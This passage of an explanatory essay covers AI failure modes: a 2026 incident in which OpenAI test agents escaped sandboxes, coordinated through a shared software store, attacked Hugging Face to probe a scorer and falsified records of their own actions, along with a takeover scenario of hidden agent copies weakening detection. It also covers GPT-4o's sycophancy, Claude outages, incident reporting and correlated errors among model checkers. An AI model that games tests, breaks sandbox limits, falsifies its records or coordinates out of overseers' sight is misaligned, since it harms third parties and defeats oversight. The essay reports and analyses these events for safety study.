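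The artificial search has another weakness. A small model is biased toward the wrong point because it lacks the ability to find the right one, whereas people fear that advanced AI might correctly identify what they want and still do something else.

Some critics found the link between length and incoherence too obvious to be interesting. They argued that everybody makes more slips on harder tasks, and that there is no reason to expect wrong goals to become more common at the same rate. Comparing attempts at the same question addresses part of this objection, since the question's difficulty did not change.

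A model that hides its goal poses a harder problem. If it behaved well whenever it might be under test, testers would see only its scattered, accidental mistakes. The researchers replied that such a model would count as biased, since it would consistently cause outcomes people did not want. This is true only if the test gives the model a chance to act on its goal, and multiple-choice questions and bug-fixing tasks offer few.

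Hägele and colleagues also argue that systems that pursue one fixed goal are extremely rare among all systems that change over time, so nobody should expect to get one without a lot of work. Critics answered that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, and training has produced plenty of them. AI companies are now working hard to build agents that can stick to a task for days. One of the researchers replied that the companies are trying to reduce total errors, which leaves open what kind of errors will remain.

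A defender of the study made a better argument for it: a system with great ability and a wrong goal has no reason to fail at random, so scattered errors are some evidence that a model isn't such a system. But the defender also thought the study was extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. The models in the study date from 2025, and their tasks were short compared with those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later.

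### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, the same day that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared. For the investigation, two people from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

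OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into one program using one specified weakness. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards against dangerous cyber work to see the models' full ability. It started tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate sandbox that was supposed to isolate it from the internet and the other agents.

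All the agents could fetch software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could use it to leave messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack, which reached Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and told the public two days later. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

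The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would also check how each agent had got its answer. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test, but METR found that they had learned to work out the answers for themselves within hours.

METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most sought both. An AI model sorted the agents into these groups, and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully. OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions.

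The scorer did not check how agents got their answers. As METR understands it, the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already knew.

### Signs of an accident

In its report, OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents.

OpenAI did not mean to set impossible tasks, but no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and its builders estimate that 30 to 40 percent cannot be solved as the instructions require. The 198 unsolved tasks are 22 percent of the test but made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

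Once agents could exchange messages, a feedback loop formed in which each discovery gave new arrivals more reason to stay and add their own. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times. When one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face and shared it, the proportion of active agents working on the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent.

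Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Agents began leaving notes in the software store in May, and one internal team saw some of this activity that month. On June 27 an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store to communicate, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 4 the agents' activity brought the store down. OpenAI replaced it, closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on July 7. The managers handling incidents still did not understand that agents were talking to one another, or why it mattered. As with the warm drain pipe at Three Mile Island, the people who saw the clues had no reason to connect them.

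The false belief about the scorer also fits Leveson's account of accidents, in which a controller acts on beliefs that no longer match the facts. The agents' work was often muddled. They set off false alarms and apologised for them, and they made very confident but wrong predictions about when their machines would restart. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help. Some hoped, for reasons METR could not establish, that the company's machines might be running part of the test.

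### Signs of a goal

The agents' work was muddled, but they pursued the same aim for days. Hundreds of them tried one approach after another to deceive the scorer or interfere with it. One coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed their notes to successors before their time ran out. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the rest.

The agents also knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did. There were exceptions: one agent refused to join, and another stopped a plan to email a researcher because the email would have been manipulative. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did.

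At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions. About 7 percent falsified parts of it, apparently as small trials. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and METR saw only rare, weak signs that they were trying to fool people.

The 97 agents with the same motive had been reading each other's messages, so a single agent's idea could have spread to all of them. Their agreement is therefore not equivalent to 97 independent results showing bias in the statistical sense. Agents that had not yet made contact provide better evidence of such bias. Many that had been given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat on their own, and the agent that founded the main message board did not know that others had set up an earlier one.

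Training had encouraged this. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that models had earned rewards for copying a hidden answer and for tampering with their surroundings when the proper tools were missing. Both behaviours became more common during the training that led to the research model. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. As with the models that learned from insecure code, behaviour that training had rewarded in one setting appeared in another.

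### The case for treating deliberate misbehaviour as the main danger

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander considers three points that make the attack seem less alarming: the safeguards were off, the sandbox may have been badly built, and AI models had been cheating on tests for years. He thinks people who use these points to deny that a misaligned AI went rogue have missed what matters.

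Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, gives the strongest version of this view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. Six months earlier, a typical case of cheating was one agent editing a test so that it would pass. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated on projects that outlasted any one of them, and some gave up their own chances in order to help the group. From this comparison, she judges that the attack was more than halfway to an AI takeover.

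Cotra argues that after another jump of the same size, agents might try to keep a hidden group of copies running inside the company that built them. She expects agents to be capable of this within about six months. The group could then weaken the systems meant to detect it and recruit newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company would be handing over more of its work, including the design of the next models, and governments and armies would come to depend on the results. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but they were trying to fool a scorer. Cotra sees no reason why they could not have hidden from people if they had been trying to fool them instead. This could be the last clear warning, because better-hidden attempts would leave less evidence.

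Safeguards also work less well against an opponent than against random faults. A barrier that stops 99 percent of random faults lets ten in a thousand through. An opponent can keep trying, and if each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 95 percent. Greater ability should make blunders rarer, but it also makes a system more effective at pursuing a wrong goal.

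The weakest step in the case is the one from cheating on a test to seeking lasting power. The agents reasoned about scores, tasks and peers, and METR reports no plan for anything beyond the test. Their willingness to sacrifice themselves for the group is some evidence of aims wider than one task, but OpenAI also trains its models to work together, and they may have been doing that in the wrong place. Cotra's six months is a forecast, and her "more than half of the way" is a judgement with no scale to check it against.

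The evidence is also open to some doubt. The investigation covered only events up to July 13, so it left out later attacks by agents on OpenAI's own systems. The records were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. Sol tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

### How the two combine

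Neither an accident nor a wrong goal is enough to explain the failure, which required both faults. Alone in a properly sealed sandbox, a model inclined to cheat would only have produced a worthless test score. The shared software store would have worked normally if the agents using it had not been inclined to cheat.

The number of agents made the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one finds it is 86 percent. If the agents are isolated, about two will escape on average, but if the first to succeed can tell the others, hundreds may escape. METR concluded that the group reached some milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have.

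An unplanned interaction between agents also helped form the habits that later led to the attack. The research model was in training while the earlier message board and the unintended internet access existed, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced agents' use of improvised channels.

Experiments could show how much each factor contributed, by changing one and leaving the rest alone.

| Change | Expected if the goal matters most | Expected if interaction matters most |
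|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot exchange messages | Many still try to get out, and some succeed | Attempts are few and soon end |
| Every task has a proper solution | Some agents still cheat when it is easier | Cheating almost stops |
| Same surroundings, but a model never rewarded for cheating | No attack | A similar attack |
| Somebody closes the route that agents are using | They search for another | They stop, or fail in some unrelated way |

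The events of July are already relevant to the last row. OpenAI closed the first weaknesses in the store, and within days agents had found others. In early experiments, OpenAI also gave a model the instructions and software that its customers use, and the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. A goal that weakens this much under different instructions is not fixed, but the result does not show what a model would do if it had learned to hide its goal.

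METR has called for independent investigators to establish the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The role of training was outside the scope of METR's own work at OpenAI, and its investigators could not question the research model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack and that its own researchers had no access either.

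## Can building in small steps and learning from feedback catch these failures?

OpenAI did not review what its training had taught the research model until the agents had broken into another company. Engineers usually learn from less harmful failures by building something small, seeing how it fails, and fixing it before adding more. This works if failures appear while the system is still small and somebody can still correct them.

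### Growing from a system that works

John Gall, a paediatrician who also studied failing systems, made an extreme case for small steps in a 1975 book. He claimed that every complex system that works grew out of a simple system that worked, and that a complex system designed from scratch cannot be made to work. *Traction Heroes Ep. 11* (2025), the notes to a podcast episode about this rule, gives the example of the speaker company Sonos, which rebuilt its app from scratch with disastrous results.

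Gall wrote half in jest and admitted that nobody knew why growing a complex system from a simple one should work. He reported a "diligent search for exceptions" but gave no count of cases. Many large systems that failed also started small.

Building in small steps should make these failures easier to find, because each step adds fewer connections to check. Ten parts can form 45 pairs. If a team assembles all ten at once and the system fails, it has 45 pairs to inspect, before it considers larger groups. If it adds one part at a time, it never has more than nine new pairs to inspect, and it knows that the earlier parts already worked together. Fisher's model gives a second reason to work in small steps, since a small change to a well-tuned system is less likely to do harm than a large one.

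Small steps can still add up to a dangerous change. At the Moerdijk plant, the catalyst changed over many years until a reaction that tests had once ruled out became possible. Hendrycks therefore defends only a weaker version of Gall's rule, that scaling up a small, safe system is more likely to succeed than building a large one from scratch. Success still isn't guaranteed, because new behaviour can appear as a system grows.

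### Why AI companies release in steps

Under its policy of "iterative deployment", OpenAI releases a model, studies how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by OpenAI, says that gradual release also gives society time to adapt and brings people the benefits of AI. The safety argument depends on AI improving continuously. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the failures of one model are a good guide to those of the next.

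The post attributes OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, to an older belief that AI advances in sudden jumps. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI had in fact released GPT-2 gradually, in four sizes over nine months. Brundage also thought the post pushed the company towards releasing any model unless someone could prove it was an immediate danger.

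OpenAI does limit the policy. It accepts that lessons from one model may not fully apply to the next, and it may confine a risky model to trusted users or a restricted setting. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already said the company would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefit and harm from releasing models shifted.

Critics doubt that the warning would come in time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that precautions which worked for one model can stop working for the next. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, argues in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that a decent chance of extinction is a reason to wait until somebody knows how to avoid it.

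Those objections concern a failure that nobody would survive to study. Two companies have described how gradual release dealt with more ordinary ones.

### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

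The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and an added training reward for the kinds of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Together, they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, but if it is right, the failure came from how the changes interacted.

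Before release, OpenAI tested the combined model as well as the individual changes. Its automated tests of behaviour looked good, but none measured flattery. A small group of users tried the model and liked it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other signs were positive.

The trial with users was an especially poor check for this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had just added to the training. If people tend to reward flattery, their ratings would both push the model towards flattery in training and raise its score in the trial. The model and its test therefore shared a weakness, as in a common-cause failure.

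Over the following weekend, OpenAI watched how people used the model and read their feedback. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the old version. That took about 24 hours, bringing the episode to five days.

### Three faults at once

Anthropic took much longer to find three faults in Claude later that year. On August 5, about 0.8 percent of requests to its Sonnet 4 model began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. From August 25, a wrong setting on other servers occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

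The third fault came from a repair. At about the same time, engineers rewrote the code that selects each next word and removed an old workaround, because they believed they had fixed the problem it was meant to address. Removing it exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding, in which a shortcut for finding the most likely words sometimes returned completely wrong results.

Then, on August 29, a routine change in how the servers shared traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, two days later, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. After one request went to the wrong server, the same user's next request was likely to go there too, so some people got much worse service than others.

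Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives several reasons why the company's tests did not expose the decline. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so scores hardly moved. The symptoms differed from one type of machine to another. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on September 17, a day before the routing repair was due to reach the last customers, on Amazon's cloud service.

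Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, including some on the live system. About seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained three more overlapping changes, this time to its programming assistant, Claude Code. One change was supposed to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the program cleared it at every turn, and Claude lost the record of why it was doing what it was doing. Human and automated reviewers, several kinds of test, and Anthropic's own staff using the product all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments had made it hard to reproduce.

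| Fault | Introduced | Corrected | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | April 24, 2025 | April 29 | 5 |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | From September 4 | 30 or more |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Claude loses the likeliest next word | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 to 12, depending on the model | 9 to 18 |
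| Claude Code reasons less by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Claude Code drops earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| An instruction to be brief makes Claude Code worse at programming | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

The slowest correction in 2026 was to Anthropic's deliberate choice to make Claude Code think less so that it would answer faster. Users preferred better answers to faster ones. A separate system prompt instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the harm only after removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop.

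Both companies learned from users and repaired the faults. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic's 2025 repairs made the next failure less likely. The earlier faults were in the servers that run Claude, and the later ones were in a product built on top, so better server checks could have worked perfectly and still not prevented the 2026 faults.

### What a clean test can establish

Some faults are too rare for a test of ordinary size to catch reliably. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about 30,000 trials. A company therefore needs about 30,000 clean trials to claim a lower rate with 95 percent confidence. The rule applied earlier to Cloudflare's files comes from this calculation. If one trial fails, the company needs about 47,000 trials in all. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a service with 500 million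 users who each send one request a week would produce 50,000 failures a week.

The calculation assumes that someone recognises a failure when it happens. A test that did not measure flattery would have missed it in GPT-4o, however many trials were run.

A fault that lowers the quality of only some answers can be hard to detect, because random variation can hide the change in the average score. If Claude normally scores 80 percent on a test of 1,000 questions, and 0.8 percent of the questions go to the wrong server and are all answered wrongly, the score falls by 0.64 points. Chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing the drop, Anthropic would need about 62,000 separate questions for each version, or fewer if both versions answered the same questions. The questions would also have to pass through the faulty routing, which is one reason to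 test the live system.

### What a small release leaves out

A staged release is meant to get around these limits by giving the new version to a small share of users and widening the share if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic used small "canary" groups in this way before its faults of 2025. The method works best for faults that one copy of a program can produce alone. If a failure requires two new copies to interact, the opportunities for it shrink with the square of the share.

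If any two of 10,000 agents may meet, there are about 50 million possible pairs. If 1 percent of the agents, or 100, run the new version, both agents run it in only 4,950 of those pairs, about one ten-thousandth of the total.

| Share running the new version | Copies under observation | Pairs of new copies | Groups of three new copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
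| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 |

Suppose a new version has two faults, one that occurs in single copies and one that occurs only when two copies interact, and each will cause ten failures a day once everyone has the new version. In a release to 1 percent of users, the single-copy fault appears about once in ten days, but the pairwise fault appears only about once in 1,000 days, and few companies would wait that long. At 10 percent, the pairwise fault appears about once in ten days. A company worried about interactions therefore learns more from a short period at a larger share than from a long one at 1 percent.

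These figures assume that agents meet at random. If the company instead gives the new version to every agent in one workplace, where they deal mainly with one another, the number of encounters between new copies rises from 1/10,000 to up to 1/100 of the number in a full release. This trial would still miss failures between agents in different workplaces.

Failures caused by overload may not appear in a small release. In the earlier example of Waymo's remote staff, 25 requests a minute overwhelmed people who could answer 20. One percent of the same fleet would send one request every four minutes and wait about three seconds for an answer. Even a year of testing at that size would not reveal the queue that forms with the full fleet. The test would be more useful if the company also cut staff capacity to 1 percent, so that the ratio of requests to staff stayed the same.

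### Harm that comes too late to learn from

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth observes that people are good at trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He concludes that if AI kills everyone, it will probably be because something broke that loop, so researchers should concentrate on what could break it.

People may train a system to hide its faults. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on his screen. The programmers stop their code from reporting errors, so he sees fewer messages while customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth fears the same result from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. This could remove some faults but leave those that people overlook.

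GPT-4o's thumbs-up reward partly fits this pattern. Training favoured answers that pleased users at the moment of rating. The trial before release did not expose this fault, but OpenAI recognised it within days of releasing the model to everyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are more worrying because some falsified records that they expected a scorer to check.

A fault can also go unnoticed because nobody asks about it. In another of Wentworth's examples, somebody gets an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works, and publishes the plans without asking whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Other faults go unnoticed because the harm takes years to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a short laboratory test could not have revealed what decades of exhaust would do to people. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality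 and helpfulness in about a year. At that rate, if an update caused a harm that took two years to appear, such as growing dependence on the chatbot for personal advice, about ten more updates would follow before anyone learned of it.

Critics answered that iteration can partly work, since RLHF may fix some faults and hide others, and that its value depends on how hard the remaining problem is. Wentworth replied that companies will fix whatever faults their customers can see, without any help from safety researchers. He concluded that further research on RLHF would matter only in a narrow range of cases between easy and hopeless, but his critics thought that range was wide.

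Others pointed to safeguards that societies already have against hidden problems. A company that serves its customers badly loses them, and a government that fails may lose an election. Wentworth accepts that markets can provide useful feedback if enough buyers can recognise a bad product. Claude Code's users could tell that their programs were getting worse, but buyers would not be able to tell whether a persuasive adviser is honest.

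Another criticism is that Wentworth should have focused his argument on irreversible harm more than on sudden jumps in ability. Trial and error may eventually find a solution, but there is no guarantee that it will do so within a fixed number of tries. If developers need ten versions to get a system right, and each version carries an independent 10 percent chance of a disaster that ends the process, they get through all ten without one only 35 percent of the time. However, people can learn from small experiments that don't risk the disaster, and what they learn can still help even if they must get the final, dangerous step right the first time.

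*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply from October 2025, considers whether a very careful team could move by small steps from an AI that mostly accepts correction to one that always does. It gives a 25 percent chance of ruin from a jump in ability, 50 percent from deception and 70 percent from confusion about the goal. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. The inputs are guesses, and the same three figures could give a chance of success anywhere from zero to 30 percent, depending on how much the dangers overlap.

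Wentworth answered that training rewards what a model says and does, and cannot directly reward how it thinks. A model may learn to sound as if it is searching itself for faults because sounding that way is rewarded. He also thinks that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related. OpenAI made that mistake when it took users' approval as a sign of good behaviour, but it discovered the mistake by watching what happened next. Wentworth's critics expect this kind of learning to continue.

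### Learning from near misses

Each company learns most easily from its own failures, so another company can repeat them, sometimes with fatal results. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had taken a clearance to approach the airport as permission to descend at once. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

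In 1976 the US aviation regulator and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and dangerous situations to NASA, including those that hurt nobody. NASA removes names from the reports and circulates warnings based on them. The regulator generally does not punish a pilot for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, which gives pilots a reason to reveal mistakes that nobody else noticed.

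Sharing reports also helps companies learn of rare events sooner. If ten companies each have a certain near miss about once in ten years and share their reports, each will hear of one about every year instead of every ten. Near-miss reports are especially useful for learning about interaction failures, because the same combination of parts may do no harm one day and a great deal on another.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers death or injury after the theft or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases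 in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some harms to health, property or rights.

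Neither law works much like the aviation system. Both focus on severe harm, so the faults in Claude probably would not have qualified, and neither would GPT-4o's flattery unless somebody had linked it to a serious injury. California accepts reports from the public as well as from developers, but it keeps them confidential and plans to publish only an annual, anonymised summary, starting in 2027. An engineer at another company could wait a year to learn of a fault, while an airline pilot might hear of one within weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish their post-mortems, but a company with a similar fault could usually keep it private.

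### Do companies stop to learn?

Feedback is of little use if a company carries on regardless, and a company that stops can lose ground to rivals that don't. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened their training environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to check how the models behaved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these decisions to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its highest category of danger in cyberattacks.

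Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many other Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to better-protected systems. The new monitoring inspects a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it reads or writes, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer and halted outside tests of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

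These pauses followed damage to other organisations. After the warnings in June and early July, OpenAI had either let the tests continue or soon restarted them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also describes a pause, which began after staff with limited access to a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. The company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI says that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Supporters of iteration would hope for this result, though the evidence is the company's own.

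OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. A gradual public release could not have prevented this failure, because the agent was still in training. It could not have protected Hugging Face either, because that attack began inside a test and most of the agents ran on a model not meant for release.

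## Do extra safeguards and backups make a complex system safer?

OpenAI responded to its agents' escapes with closer monitoring and stronger barriers. Most organisations do something similar after a failure that their tests missed, hoping that a new safeguard will catch what the old ones let through. The new safeguard helps less the more often it fails on the same occasions as the old ones.

Suppose three checkers examine every change to a system, and each misses 5 percent of the faults. If they miss faults independently, the probability that all three miss a given fault is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose that a fifth of each checker's misses, or 1 percent of all faults, are of a kind that none of the three can detect. Together the checkers now miss about 1 fault in 100, which is 80 times as many, although each still misses only 5 percent. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot would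 barely reduce the number of missed faults.

Backups can fail together when they depend on the same parts, which is called common-cause failure. At Three Mile Island, two shut valves blocked the water from all three emergency feedwater pumps, and adding more pumps on the same lines would not have helped.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In 1978, software engineers proposed N-version programming for critical programs. Separate teams write their own versions of the same program, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. Such a system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that condition directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

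Twenty-seven students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests.

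Two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if the programs had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed. A program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from California failed on all of those too. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

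The students had not copied from each other, but they found the same things difficult. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

Supporters of the method objected strongly enough that the researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they had noted that the experiment covered one problem and short programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They claimed only that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

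Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They varied the model, the agent software and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the next million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they measured the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

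Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, and a vote among three failed on 131. But judging by the published counts, voting seems to have removed mostly the mistakes that only one program made. One very bad program accounts for 218 of the 387, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Another 18 programs seem to have shared the same 419 failures. If they shared exactly those, this one mistake would have caused an average of 157 failures per program before voting and 131 after it. Voting would then have reduced these failures by only a sixth, and they would make up nearly all of those that remained.

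Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in a wider study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 percent of the gain there would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30 percent.

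### Models that make the same mistakes

Companies now often use one AI model to check another's work, and many choose a checker from a different developer in the hope that it will have different weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make different mistakes by comparing 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

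Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. These shared errors make a model too lenient when it grades weaker ones, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Later studies express the loss as an effective number of checkers. Correlation, written ρ, measures how far two checkers' errors coincide, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If *n* checkers have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their verdicts is only as steady as that of this many independent checkers:

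effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

However many checkers join, the result stays below 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand of them are worth less than two.

Three studies report such figures. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) compared seven models' answers to a set of questions.

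| Panel | Members | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
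| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Seven models (*Wavering Oracles*) | 7 | 0.29 | 2.6 |

The three leading models in the second row were each right on 91 to 93 percent of pairs. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

An effective number can make a shared weakness seem mild, because it measures how steady an average is, while safety often depends on the rare case in which every checker is wrong. The three checkers in the opening example have a correlation of about 0.19 and an effective number of 2.2, which is only modestly below three, but all three miss the same fault 80 times as often as independent checkers would.

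All nine judges on Kohli's panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all miss fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would reach about 94 percent. Some of the shared errors may be defensible, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people and many of the items were ambiguous.

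Voting among models can even be less accurate than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. In *Wavering Oracles*, a vote among seven models scored 88.6 percent, while the best of them scored 95.3 percent. These comparisons slightly understate the value of voting, since a user has to choose the best model before seeing the scores.

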